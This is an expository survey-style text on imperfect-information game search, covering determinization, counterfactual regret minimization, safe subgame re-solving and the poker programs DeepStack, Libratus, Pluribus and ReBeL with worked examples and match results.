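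To measure how far this leaves the method from equilibrium, Schmid and colleagues ran a separate information-set search from every information state of a poker game and computed the exploitability of the resulting policy. With the best settings they tried, the policy was still exploitable for 465 mbb/h, almost half a big blind per hand.

*Online Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling, 2015) proposed Online Outcome Sampling, a search that adapts an equilibrium-finding method from poker research to run during play. According to the review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), it consistently came close to equilibrium in the paper's tests, while information-set MCTS did not. But Online Outcome Sampling did worse than information-set MCTS at short time limits when Arjonilla and colleagues played several methods against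 a determinization program in small versions of Dark Chess, Dark Hex and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves.

### Why determinization often works anyway

Long and colleagues studied why determinization kept winning at bridge and Skat despite two well-known errors. They generated 10,000 artificial games for each combination of settings and played determinization against an equilibrium policy. Determinization did worst when the last moves could still change the result. In such games the search always finds that it can win later, so it treats its early moves as unimportant. It did very well when hidden information was revealed quickly, because the game soon became one of perfect information.

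In trick-taking card games, every card played reveals something, and the last few plays rarely change who wins. From measurements of real Skat games, Long and colleagues estimated that determinization loses only about 0.1 points per game to an equilibrium player, on a scale where a win is +1 and a loss is −1. They also checked 3,000 Skat endgames that were still undecided with three tricks left. Determinization's mistakes there would lose a player about 11 tournament points over a typical 180-deal event, where luck alone produces a standard deviation of 778.

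In poker, private cards stay hidden until the end of the hand. In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium player loses 0.056 bets per game in the first seat and wins 0.056 in the second. Determinization got the same results against an equilibrium opponent, but it lost 0.083 in the first seat and 0.166 in the second against an opponent playing the best response to it. The second-seat result is 0.22 bets per game worse than equilibrium, a weakness that play against an equilibrium opponent did not reveal.

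### AlphaZe∗∗

*AlphaZe∗∗* (Blüml, Czech and Kersting, 2023) tests how well AlphaZero handles hidden information with as few changes as possible. The program samples a few possible arrangements of the hidden information, runs AlphaZero's search on each, and averages the move probabilities. It averages probabilities instead of values so that samples in which the program is winning don't dominate the choice. The training loop and loss function are the same as AlphaZero's.

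The main test was Barrage Stratego, a short form of Stratego in which each side has eight pieces whose ranks stay hidden until they fight. After training for about 16 days on three graphics processors, the program played 200 games against each of five opponents. Four were bots with handwritten rules from a 2012 university programming competition. The fifth was P2SRO, a leading learned program whose training method repeatedly adds new policies that do well against a mixture of the existing ones. The table gives each program's win rates in per cent, with the opponents across the top and P2SRO's results against the same bots in the last row.

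| Program | Asmodeus | Celsius | Celsius 1.1 | Vixen | P2SRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZe∗∗, 800 positions per sample | 58 | 38 | 34 | 46 | 4 |
| AlphaZe∗∗, 25,000 positions per sample | 74 | 72 | 68 | 68 | 16 |
| P2SRO | 81 | 70 | 69 | 65 | – |

With the larger search, AlphaZe∗∗ did about as well against the four bots as P2SRO did, which is surprising for a method that makes both of the errors Frank and Basin described. Stratego suits it because fights reveal pieces, so the game moves toward perfect information as it goes on. The bots are also not very strong. Blüml and colleagues note that DeepNash, a learned program for full-size Stratego, wins over 98% of its games against bots of this kind.

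With ten squares of the board blocked and no retraining, AlphaZe∗∗ won about 40% of its games against P2SRO, up from 16%. The paper interprets this as a sign that AlphaZe∗∗ copes better with new rules. That is plausible, since its search looks ahead under the new rules while P2SRO plays straight from what it has learned, but the evidence comes from a single variant.

The other game was Dark Hex, a version of Hex in which players cannot see each other's stones. The program played it only against a random player and versions of itself, so the results show that the program learns but not how strong it is.

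In Barrage Stratego, the program played better with three sampled positions per move than with six or twelve. The paper attributes this to strategy fusion, because the more the sampled positions differ, the less sense it makes to average their best moves. The program also draws new samples every turn, so it sometimes switches plans from one move to the next.

Blüml and colleagues measured Elo and win rates but not exploitability, which they considered impractical for games of this size, and they state that they cannot prove the method approaches equilibrium. In their table, AlphaZe∗∗ and P2SRO do about equally well against the four bots, but P2SRO wins more than 80% of the games between them, so results against the bots are a poor guide to how exploitable AlphaZe∗∗ is. P2SRO had never trained against AlphaZe∗∗, so an opponent built to exploit AlphaZe∗∗ could do at least as well.

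## How poker programs approximate equilibrium play

Poker programs find their mixed policies by having two copies of a player adjust to each other, often millions of times. Each adjustment depends on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by making a different move.

### Regret matching

In each iteration, the program calculates what every move would have earned against the opponent's current policy and subtracts what its own policy earned to get the move's regret. It keeps a running total of each move's regret. Its next policy plays each move with probability proportional to that total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it plays all moves with equal probability. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published this rule, regret matching, in 2000.

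The rock-paper-scissors game with double scissors is small enough to work through by hand. Its equilibrium is 0.4 rock, 0.4 paper and 0.2 scissors. Both players start by choosing each move a third of the time. Because the game is symmetric and both players use the same policy, each earns 0 on average, so a move's regret is what it would have earned against the current policy.

| Iteration | Current policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Regret of each move | Running totals |
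|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, −1/3, 0 | 1/3, −1/3, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −2 | 1/3, 2/3, −2 |
| 3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | −2/3, 1/3, 2/3 | −1/3, 1, −4/3 |

Rock earns (0 − 1 + 2)/3 = 1/3 against the even mixture and is the only move with a positive total, so the second policy is all rock. Paper earns 1 against all rock, and scissors loses 2. Rock and paper now have totals of 1/3 and 2/3, so the third policy plays them in that ratio. Rock loses 2/3 against that mixture, which brings its total down to −1/3. Paper is then the only move with a positive total, so the fourth policy is all paper.

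Always playing paper loses 2 points per round to scissors. The policies keep cycling in this way, and according to *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019), the latest policy does not converge to an equilibrium in most versions of the method used for poker, but the average of all the policies does. The first four policies average to 42% rock, 50% paper and 8% scissors, which loses at most 0.25 points per round.

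This follows from the running totals. Paper's total after four iterations is 1, so paper would have earned an average of 0.25 against the four policies, which is the same as earning 0.25 against their average. In this game, the largest average regret therefore equals the exploitability of the average policy. If the average regrets shrink to zero, no reply can beat the average policy. Exploitability does not fall steadily, and after the fifth iteration it is back up to 0.37.

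The average regrets shrink because regret matching limits how fast the totals can grow. Each iteration increases the sum of the squares of the positive totals by at most the sum of the squares of the new regrets, plus twice the sum of each positive total multiplied by that move's new regret. Regret matching makes the second amount zero because it plays moves in proportion to the positive totals. In the third iteration, for example, it is 2 × (1/3 × −2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3) = 0. If there are A moves and the payoffs span a range Δ, the sum of squares therefore grows by at most AΔ² per iteration. After T iterations, no total can exceed Δ√(AT), so no average regret can exceed Δ√A/√T.

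Here Δ is 4 and A is 3, so after 10,000 iterations the average policy loses at most 0.07 per round. The guaranteed error falls with the square root of T, so halving it takes four times as many iterations.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

A poker hand involves a series of decisions, and a player's regret at one depends on what happens at the others. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which runs regret matching separately at every information state and still approaches an equilibrium of the whole game.

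It needs a way to say what a move is worth at one information state. The counterfactual value of move a at information state s is

v(s,a) = Σ q(h) · u(h,a)

The sum runs over the situations h that the player cannot tell apart at s. The weight q(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead to h, leaving out the player's own moves. u(h,a) is the average payoff if the player makes move a at h and both players then follow their current policies.

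Suppose Ben bets 600 on the last card, and Ann knows he is equally likely to have reached this point with a strong hand or a weak one. Compared with folding, calling wins her 1,200 against a weak hand and loses 600 against a strong one. If Ben's current policy bets every hand, strong and weak hands each have a weight of 0.5, and calling is worth 0.5 × 1,200 − 0.5 × 600 = 300. If Ann's current policy calls half the time, that policy is worth 150. Her regret is then +150 for calling and −150 for folding, so she will call more often in the next iteration. If Ben bet all of his strong hands but only half of his weak ones, the weak hands' weight would be 0.25, calling would be worth 0, and Ann's regret would be 0 for both actions.

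The weights leave out Ann's own moves because her current policy may fold this hand before the first round of betting ends. If the weights included her probability of reaching this point, they would be zero and she would never learn how to play the hand in later rounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that weighting by the opponent's moves allows updates to continue at information states the player rarely visits.

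CFR repeats the following steps, with t counting the iterations:

1. Compute the counterfactual value of every move at every information state under the current policies.
2. Compute the regrets: rᵗ(s,a) = vᵗ(s,a) − Σ πᵗ(s,b) vᵗ(s,b), where πᵗ(s,b) is the current probability of move b and the sum runs over all moves.
3. Add them to the running totals: Rᵗ(s,a) = Rᵗ⁻¹(s,a) + rᵗ(s,a).
4. Set the next policy by regret matching: πᵗ⁺¹(s,a) = max(Rᵗ(s,a), 0) / Σ max(Rᵗ(s,b), 0), or equal probabilities if no total is positive.

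When the program stops, it outputs its average policy across iterations. At each information state, it weights each iteration's policy by the probability that the player's own policy reached that state, so an iteration in which the player almost never got there has little effect.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information states. If both players' average regret is below ε, their average policies form a 2ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing policy. The bound on overall regret is the regret-matching bound multiplied by the number of information states, so it also shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

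The bound is far too pessimistic in practice. Zinkevich and colleagues ran two billion iterations on a simplified form of limit hold'em with 57 million information states, sampling one deal of the cards per iteration and skipping the rest of the tree. For those numbers, the general bound is around a thousand times the range of payoffs, so it guarantees nothing, although they also proved a tighter bound specific to poker. After less than 14 days on four processors, their policy could lose only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand within the simplified game.

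CFR+, the version that essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em in 2015, resets negative regret totals to zero after every iteration, so a move that did badly early on can return as soon as it starts to look good. In the double-scissors game, this brings scissors back in the fourth policy, one iteration earlier than with ordinary regret matching. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, CFR+ converges at a rate of about 1/T in practice.

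### The cost of simplifying

Heads-up no-limit hold'em is too big for a program to search its full game tree even once, so programs solved an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. Moravčík and colleagues estimate that this reduced the full game to about 10^14 situations. When an opponent bet an amount the smaller game did not include, the program rounded the bet to a size that was included.

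Rounding left large weaknesses in these programs' play. In 2015 one such program, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/g. A stronger test, local best response, uses a program's own probabilities to work out which hands the program could hold, then picks the reply that looks best assuming no further betting. It won more than 3,000 mbb/g against four leading programs, four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

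The obvious remedy is to search during play, as chess programs do, and solve the current situation in more detail. This was difficult in poker because positions have no fixed value to use where the search stops, and solving part of the game on its own can make the player easier to beat.

### Public states, ranges and depth limits

A public state is everything that all players have seen up to a given point in the game. In poker, it consists of the bets and the face-up cards. Once all five face-up cards are dealt, 47 cards remain, so based on public information alone, each player could hold any of 1,081 two-card hands.

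A player's range gives the probability of each of these hands, given the public state and that player's policy. Each action updates the range by Bayes' rule. If Ben's range is half strong and half weak hands, and his policy bets all the strong ones and half the weak ones, then after a bet it is two thirds strong and one third weak. Schmid and colleagues point out that chess is the simplest case, because each public state contains only one information state per player, which has probability 1.

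Ranges make it possible to stop a search early. In the double-scissors game, suppose the search stops after the first player's hidden move. The public state is the same whatever the move was, but the range is the mixture r, p and s that the first player used. If the second player replies as well as possible, the first player's value is

−max(2s − p, r − 2s, 2p − 2r)

This is highest, at 0, for the equilibrium mixture, so a search with access to this function can find that mixture.

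In poker, the function has to return a value for every hand each player might hold, because CFR needs one at each information state. The ranges also change in every iteration of CFR, so the program has to re-evaluate the function each time, whereas a chess program needs to evaluate a position only once.

### Re-solving and the option to leave

The other obstacle was non-locality, meaning that the right play depends on branches that were not played. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails, and only the first player sees it. That player can sell the coin, gaining 0.50 on heads and losing 0.50 on tails, or play on. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses the side, and the first player loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. The second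 player's best policy is to guess heads a quarter of the time. The first player then does equally well by selling or playing on, whichever side the coin shows, and averages 0.

Now suppose the second player has a rough plan for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint. In the blueprint, the first player plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The second player guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which gives the first player 1. This plan is poor because the first player can sell on heads for 0.50 and play on with tails for an average of 0.50.

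The simplest way to improve the second player's plan is to assume that the first player has followed the blueprint so far. The coin would then be heads 60% of the time when the first player plays on, so the second player should always guess heads. But the first player can instead sell every heads and play on with every tails, earning 0.50 on heads and 1 on tails, an average of 0.75. The search has therefore left the second player worse off than the poor plan it started from.

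Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, kept the guarantee by solving a slightly different game. In this game, the opponent sees the hidden information and then either enters the subgame or ends the game at once for a fixed amount, which is what the opponent could have earned in the subgame against the old policy. In Coin Toss, that amount is 0 on heads and 0.50 on tails. If the second player always guesses heads, the first player now takes the 0 on heads and enters only on tails, so always guessing heads loses. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes the option as letting the opponent hypothetically choose any earlier strategy.

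The solution must hold the first player to at most 0 on heads and 0.50 on tails. If the second player never forfeits, guessing heads with probability q gives the first player 1 − 2q on heads and 2q − 1 on tails, so q can be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. The first player averages 0.25 when q is 1/2 and 0.50, the same as before, when q is 3/4. Apart from errors in the calculation, re-solving this way cannot make a policy more exploitable than the old one. Burch and colleagues designed it to save memory. A program could store one value per hand at the start of a subgame, discard the policy for the rest of the subgame and rebuild it when needed.

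The guarantee can also be too strict. The best value of q is 1/4, but the limit on heads rules this out, because it would give the first player 0.50 there instead of 0. Allowing 0.50 would do no harm, since the first player could have had that much by selling. Brown and Sandholm therefore raised the fixed amount by whatever the opponent gave up to enter the subgame.

They measured the effect of re-solving in poker games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. These are the results, in mbb per hand, when the program re-solved once on the final betting round:

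| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No re-solving | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Trusting the blueprint | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe re-solving | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Trusting the blueprint gave the best result in the small game but by far the worst in the large one. Safe re-solving cut exploitability at least fourfold in all three games.

### DeepStack

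Before play, DeepStack trains neural networks to estimate counterfactual values, rather than computing a policy for the whole game. The networks take the pot size, the face-up cards and both players' ranges as input, and output a value for each hand each player could hold.

Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks backwards from the end of the game. They generated ten million random situations just after the fourth public card and solved each with 1,000 iterations of CFR+, which took more than 175 years of processor time on 6,144 cores. After training the first network on these solutions, they solved a million situations just after the third card, using the first network to supply values where the search stopped, and trained a second network on the results. A third, smaller network speeds up decisions before any public cards appear.

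During play, DeepStack re-solves the game every time it has to act. It stores only its own range and, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on what the opponent can win with that hand. After its own action, it updates its range by Bayes' rule and takes new limits from the solution it has just computed. After a new card, it takes the limits computed for that card and removes from its range any hands that have become impossible. After the opponent's action, it changes nothing, because the existing limits already allow for the opponent's best action.

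This procedure solves the problem of unexpected bets. If Ben bets 437 chips, DeepStack starts a new search with exactly 437 chips added to the pot. It also doesn't need to track Ben's range. In the modified game, Ben can end play with any hand and receive that hand's limit, and CFR works out which hands would do better by continuing. DeepStack does use an estimate of Ben's range on the first action of a round to speed up the calculation.

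Each search covers folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything. On the first two betting rounds it looks ahead to the end of the round, where the networks estimate the value of the remaining play, and on the last two it solves to the end of the game. The resulting trees have about ten million decision points, and one graphics card solves them in under five seconds.

Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the networks' errors are below ε and each search runs T iterations, the exploitability of the resulting play is below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend only on the game. The proof does not cover DeepStack as it played the matches, because the program limited the bet sizes it considered. In principle, its limits on the opponent's earnings also void the proof. The proof bases those limits on what the opponent's best response would earn, but DeepStack bases them on what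 the opponent earned in self-play, because this gave less exploitable play in tests on smaller games.

For the match, the International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 professionals from 17 countries. Each had four weeks in November and December 2016 to play 3,000 hands, with prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars for the top three. They played 44,852 hands, and DeepStack won by 492 mbb/g in chips. After correction for luck with AIVAT, which cut the standard deviation by 85%, the margin was 486 ± 40 mbb/g. Only 11 players finished all their hands, and DeepStack beat them by an estimated 394 mbb/g. Its lead was statistically significant against ten of them.

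That is about ten times the margin professionals consider sizable, but few of the opponents had much incentive to play well and, as Brown and Sandholm later pointed out, they were not specialists in the two-player game. Stronger evidence that DeepStack has few weaknesses is that local best response lost to it by at least 350 mbb/g in every setting. That test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so a cleverer opponent might find a weakness.

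### Libratus

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, has a blueprint strategy for the whole game. They computed it with a sampling version of CFR. In each simulated hand, one player tries every possible action and updates its regrets, while the other picks one action at a time from its current strategy. The two then swap roles. The program usually skips actions with very negative regret, which made the computation about three times faster.

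The blueprint is detailed early in the hand, where it distinguishes every hand and allows many bet sizes. It is much coarser later, and on the last round it sorts 2.4 billion possibilities into 1.25 million groups. Libratus uses this coarse part only to estimate how much each of the opponent's hands should earn, never to choose its own actions. These estimates supply the fixed amounts for re-solving.

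From the third betting round on, Libratus solves the rest of the hand in real time, without grouping any cards. Whenever the opponent bets an amount missing from its tree, it solves a new subgame that includes that bet, a method Brown and Sandholm call nested subgame solving. In a small test game, exploitability was 119 mbb per hand with this method and 1,465 with rounding. Libratus is not perfectly safe either, because when it first reaches the third round it assumes the opponent has followed the blueprint. This often works well and requires less stored information, and Libratus re-solves safely after that.

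Each night during its match, Libratus also patched its blueprint. It picked three first-round bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that were far from any size in its tree, then computed responses to them. This made the program harder to exploit, but did not target the habits of particular opponents.

Libratus played its match from January 11 to 30, 2017, against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the two-player game. The four players played 120,000 hands and shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four. Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand and beat each of them individually. The match is better evidence of superhuman play than DeepStack's, because the opponents were stronger, had more hands in which to find weaknesses and had more money at stake.

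Libratus's strength came mostly from search. Its blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, by 8 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 15. With nested solving, Libratus won by 63, with a margin of 28. DeepStack had never played a match against an earlier leading program, so it is hard to compare with Libratus. Brown and Sandholm measured Libratus's exploitability only in smaller variants of poker.

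### Pluribus

Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's six-player program, also relies on CFR, though without an equilibrium guarantee. With more than two players, CFR still drives every player's average regret to zero, but low regret no longer implies an equilibrium.

Pluribus computed its blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server, for about $144 at cloud prices. It searches from the second betting round on, using an idea from *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) in place of DeepStack's range-based networks. Where the search stops, each player picks one of four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or a version of it that leans toward folding, calling or raising. This choice pushes the searcher toward a balanced mixture, because an opponent can respond to a one-sided strategy, as a rock-paper-scissors player would switch to paper against someone who always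 played rock.

In one experiment, 13 professionals took turns, five at a time, playing 10,000 hands against one copy of Pluribus. Pluribus won by 48 mbb per hand after the correction for luck, with a standard error of 25. In another, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies, which won by an average of 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both results are statistically significant, though by a much smaller margin than Libratus's.

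### What was special to poker

The theory behind these programs covers any two-player zero-sum game in which players remember what they have seen, but the programs relied on several features of poker that many other games lack.

Every bet in poker is visible, and only the cards are hidden. Both players therefore always agree on the public state, and they can infer something about each other's hands from the betting. In a game with hidden moves, such as dark chess, the public state contains much less information, and the players may have very different ideas of what has happened.

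There are also few hidden possibilities, because a 52-card deck has only 1,326 two-card hands. A range is therefore a list of at most 1,326 numbers. DeepStack shortened this list by sorting hands into 1,000 groups of similar strength before passing the ranges to its main networks. Games with millions of hidden arrangements would need lists too long to store or feed to a network.

Similar bets have similar effects, so a program can ignore most of them. DeepStack's developers compared small sets of bets against a much larger set on 100 random last-round situations. After 1,000 iterations, a tree with only folding, calling, a pot-sized bet and betting everything had an average error of about 26 mbb/g, compared with 18 for the largest tree, which had nine times as many decision points. Chess has no equivalent, because moving a piece one square further can turn a winning move into a losing one.

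Poker hands are short, so Libratus and DeepStack could solve the last two betting rounds to the end of the hand. DeepStack needed expert knowledge to generate its training data. It drew pot sizes from a distribution modelled on older programs and assigned probabilities to hands according to their strength. Brown and colleagues compare learning from random situations to learning Go from random arrangements of stones, most of which would never come up in a real game.

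## Searching over beliefs: ReBeL

DeepStack's networks already estimated values from a public state and both players' ranges, but Moravčík and colleagues had to make up the training situations, using poker knowledge to make them realistic. In 2020, Brown and colleagues, then at Facebook, published ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning), which gets its situations from self-play, as AlphaZero does. ReBeL treats the players' beliefs as part of the position, which turns a game with hidden information into a perfect-information game.

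### A card game with a referee

Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a card game. Two players each get one private card from a deck of 52 and take turns to fold, call or raise. In a second version of the game, the players can't see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each of the 52 cards. The referee looks at the player's card, picks an action at random using the probabilities announced for that card, and plays it.

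Both players hear every announcement, so both can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each player is to hold each card. Neither knows anything that the other doesn't. The position consists of the public actions so far (the public state) and 52 probabilities for each player (that player's range). Together these are called a public belief state. A move is a list of 156 probabilities.

Garrido-Merchán works out a smaller example for Kuhn poker, where the cards are a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose the first player always checks with a jack or queen and checks two times in three with a king. After a check, the weights of the three cards are 1, 1 and 2/3, so their probabilities are 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. A value network needs these probabilities as input. If its input is only the check, the position has no definite value, and if its input is the first player's actual card, it evaluates a position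 that the opponent cannot react to, because the opponent cannot see that card.

The idea comes from research on teams and games whose members know different things. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012) showed that beliefs based on the players' common information can serve as the state of such a game. Garrido-Merchán gives the modern statement for two-player zero-sum games, assuming that the rules and both players' policies are common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on). The game with public observations then has an equivalent perfect-information game. Its positions are public belief states, its moves are rules that assign move probabilities to every information state, and its starting value is the same as the original game's. Garrido-Merchán adds that an equilibrium of the new game gives an equilibrium of the original,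 but this can fail for the player who moves second.

### The value of a belief

In rock-paper-scissors with double scissors, the public belief state after the first player's hidden move is the mixture (r, p, s) that the first player used. Its value to the first player is the lowest of that player's average winnings against rock, paper and scissors:

V(r, p, s) = min(p − 2s, 2s − r, 2r − 2p)

If each move has probability 1/3, the three terms are −1/3, 1/3 and 0, so V is −1/3. At the equilibrium mixture of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, all three terms are 0, so V is 0.

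No mixture does better than 0, because the terms always satisfy

0.4(p − 2s) + 0.4(2s − r) + 0.2(2r − 2p) = 0

If their weighted average is zero, the smallest cannot be above zero, and it equals zero only when all three do. All three are zero only when p = r = 2s, which is the equilibrium, so a one-step search that maximizes V finds the equilibrium. The weights in the equation are the second player's equilibrium policy.

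V is the minimum of three linear functions, so it is concave, and a search that keeps climbing cannot get stuck below the maximum. Brown and colleagues prove that the equilibrium value is concave in the first player's range in every two-player zero-sum game. This is because the first player's value is linear in that range when the second player's policy is fixed, and the equilibrium value is the minimum of these linear functions over all the second player's policies.

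The search also needs to know in which direction V increases, and the values of the information states provide this. At the even mixture, the second player's best reply is rock, against which rock, paper and scissors earn 0, 1 and −2. These are also the coefficients of r, p and s in p − 2s, the term that determines V there. So a network that outputs a value for every information state, as CFR requires, also gives the slope of V.

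Here are the first three iterations of regret matching for the first player, with a perfect network supplying the values:

| Iteration | Current policy (rock, paper, scissors) | V | Second player's best reply | Value of each move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −0.33 | Rock | 0, 1, −2 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.80, 0 | −1.20 | Scissors | 2, −2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.87, 0.13, 0 | −0.87 | Paper | −1, 0, 2 |

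As before, the current policy swings widely while the average policy approaches 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

### How ReBeL learns

ReBeL plays both sides of each training game and repeats these steps until the game ends:

1. Build the part of the game that lies a limited distance ahead of the current public belief state. In poker this runs to the end of the betting round.
2. Run CFR on it. On every iteration, work out the beliefs that the current policies would produce at each point where the search stops, and ask the value network for the value of every information state there.
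3. Average the values at the starting point over all iterations. The beliefs there and these averages become a training example for the value network.
4. Pick one iteration at random, play that iteration's policies until reaching a point where the search stops, and start again from the beliefs there.

Early in training the network's values are useless, but searches near the end of the game use real payoffs, so accurate values spread backwards from late situations to early ones. AlphaZero trains its value network on the final result of the game, whereas ReBeL trains on the result of its own search. Brown and colleagues note that ReBeL could also learn from final results, which would be noisier but would not carry over the network's own errors.

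Step 4 uses a random iteration because the search needs values for many beliefs before it reaches a solution. In the table above, it needs a value for 80% paper, although no good player would mix that way. If the training games followed only the final average policy, the network would never learn about such beliefs. One of the two players also makes a random move a quarter of the time, so that the training data includes positions that good play would avoid.

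An optional policy network learns the policies that searches produce and gives later searches a starting point. This reduces the number of iterations needed, but ReBeL converges without it. Brown and colleagues proved that with T iterations per search, the error in the learned values is at most a constant divided by √T for any belief that can come up in play. The proof replaces the neural network with an idealized memory that returns the latest value computed for each belief, so it does not establish how well a real network generalizes.

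### Playing without knowing the opponent's policy

In training, ReBeL has access to both players' policies, so it can calculate the beliefs exactly. A human opponent doesn't reveal their policy. As in Coin Toss, it is dangerous to assume that the opponent followed a computed policy, even a nearly perfect one. Suppose ReBeL moves second in the double-scissors game and has calculated that the first player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4001, 0.3999 and 0.2. Always playing paper is then a best reply. If ReBeL does so, an opponent who knows how the program works can always play scissors and win 2 points per round.

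Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, trace the problem to the referee game, where the first player has to announce a policy and cannot change it afterwards. If the first player announces 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, every reply earns 0, so always playing paper is part of an equilibrium of the referee game. In the original game, the first player could switch to scissors. The paper proves that an equilibrium of the belief game can translate into a policy that is as exploitable as a policy can be. The equivalence therefore preserves the game's value but does not guarantee a sound policy for the second player.

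DeepStack handled this by giving the opponent the option of leaving for a fixed amount. ReBeL instead runs the training procedure again during the match. It picks a random iteration from its search, assumes both players followed that iteration's policies, and continues from the resulting beliefs. With only the three iterations in the table, the second player would play rock, scissors or paper with equal probability. With more iterations, the proportions approach 0.4 rock, 0.4 paper and 0.2 scissors, because the first player's regrets are measured against these replies. Once the average regret is small, no move earns more than about 0 against the average reply, so that average is an equilibrium policy. Each single reply is still exploitable, but the opponent doesn't know which iteration ReBeL picked.

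Brown and colleagues proved that this play approaches an equilibrium as the network's error shrinks and the number of iterations grows. It needs no extra constraints, but Sokota and colleagues list practical drawbacks. ReBeL must follow the policy it found until the end of the stretch it searched, so it cannot search again after every move. It must also use as many iterations in a match as it did in training.

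They propose rewarding both players slightly for randomizing, so that each subgame has only one equilibrium, which carries over to the original game. In the double-scissors game, the ordinary objective left the second player highly exploitable, while gradually shrinking this reward brought exploitability toward zero. They tested this only on very small games.

### Heads-up poker

ReBeL uses less poker knowledge than DeepStack or Libratus. It still relies on bet sizes chosen by hand, with at most nine actions per decision, and adds any unexpected bet to its tree. But it never groups similar hands, and it uses one value network for the whole game. DeepStack could solve the last two betting rounds to the end of the hand, so it needed learned values at only three stages. ReBeL always stops at the end of the current round and needs them at six stages, so errors have more chances to build up.

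The main evidence that self-play matters comes from a smaller game in which both players automatically check or call for the first two rounds. Brown and colleagues could compute exploitability in this game for one fixed set of four public cards. With self-play training, ReBeL was about as hard to exploit as a policy from 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. Leading poker programs use between 100 and 1,000 iterations. A network trained on random beliefs instead learned nothing useful.

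For full heads-up no-limit hold'em, ReBeL generated its training games on 90 machines with eight graphics processors each. Dong Kim, one of the four professionals who had lost to Libratus, then played 7,500 hands against it from home, playing up to four games at once. ReBeL took at most five seconds per decision. It won by 165 mbb/g (standard error 69) after the correction for luck, and by 358 mbb/g (standard error 188) in actual chips.

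The corrected result is statistically significant, but it comes from one person and a sixteenth as many hands as Libratus's match. It does not show that ReBeL is better than Libratus, because Libratus's margin over Kim was 29 mbb/g with a standard error of 78, so luck could explain the difference between the two bots' results. Kim also had limited financial incentive to keep his losses small. His pay started at $1 per hand and fell with his losses to a minimum of $0.75 at a loss of 50 mbb/g, although he did not know his exact score while playing.

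ReBeL's results against other programs are mixed. It beat Baby Tartanian8 by 9 mbb/g, with a standard error of 4, while Libratus had beaten the same program by 63. It also beat Slumbot by 45. Encouragingly, local best response, which searches for a program's weaknesses, lost 881 mbb/g to ReBeL, compared with 383 to DeepStack.

The convergence proof does not cover the version that played Kim. That version's search evaluated beliefs under the average policy so far instead of the current policy, using a shortcut that Brown and colleagues could not prove sound. An otherwise identical program that used the proven method lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 mbb/g.

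### Liar's Dice

The second test was Liar's Dice. Each player secretly rolls some dice, and the players take turns making rising bids about how many dice in total show a certain face. The highest face is wild. When a player challenges a bid, the winner depends on whether the bid was true. Brown and colleagues used versions small enough to compute exploitability, and ReBeL searched two moves ahead with 1,024 iterations. The table gives the exploitability in the three larger versions. The full-game row shows the result of running CFR on the whole game for the same number of iterations.

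| Method | One die each, 5 faces | One die each, 6 faces | Two dice each, 3 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-game CFR | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ReBeL | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

ReBeL's exploitability is low but roughly ten times that of full-game CFR. ReBeL's figures are upper bounds because they average the policies from a finite number of playthroughs. The experiment is useful because it tests the theory in a second game, using search with a learned network, where exploitability can be measured precisely enough to reveal any failure to converge. There would be no practical reason to use ReBeL on a game this small.

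The team released its code for Liar's Dice but not for poker, because ReBeL can work out a policy for any stack and bet sizes within seconds, which would make it useful for cheating.

### Perfect information as a special case

In a chess position, each player has only one possible information state, so the ranges add no information and the network's input is just the position. ReBeL then learns a value for each position from self-play with search. Brown and colleagues say that it "simplifies to an algorithm similar to AlphaZero", with the type of search as the major difference.

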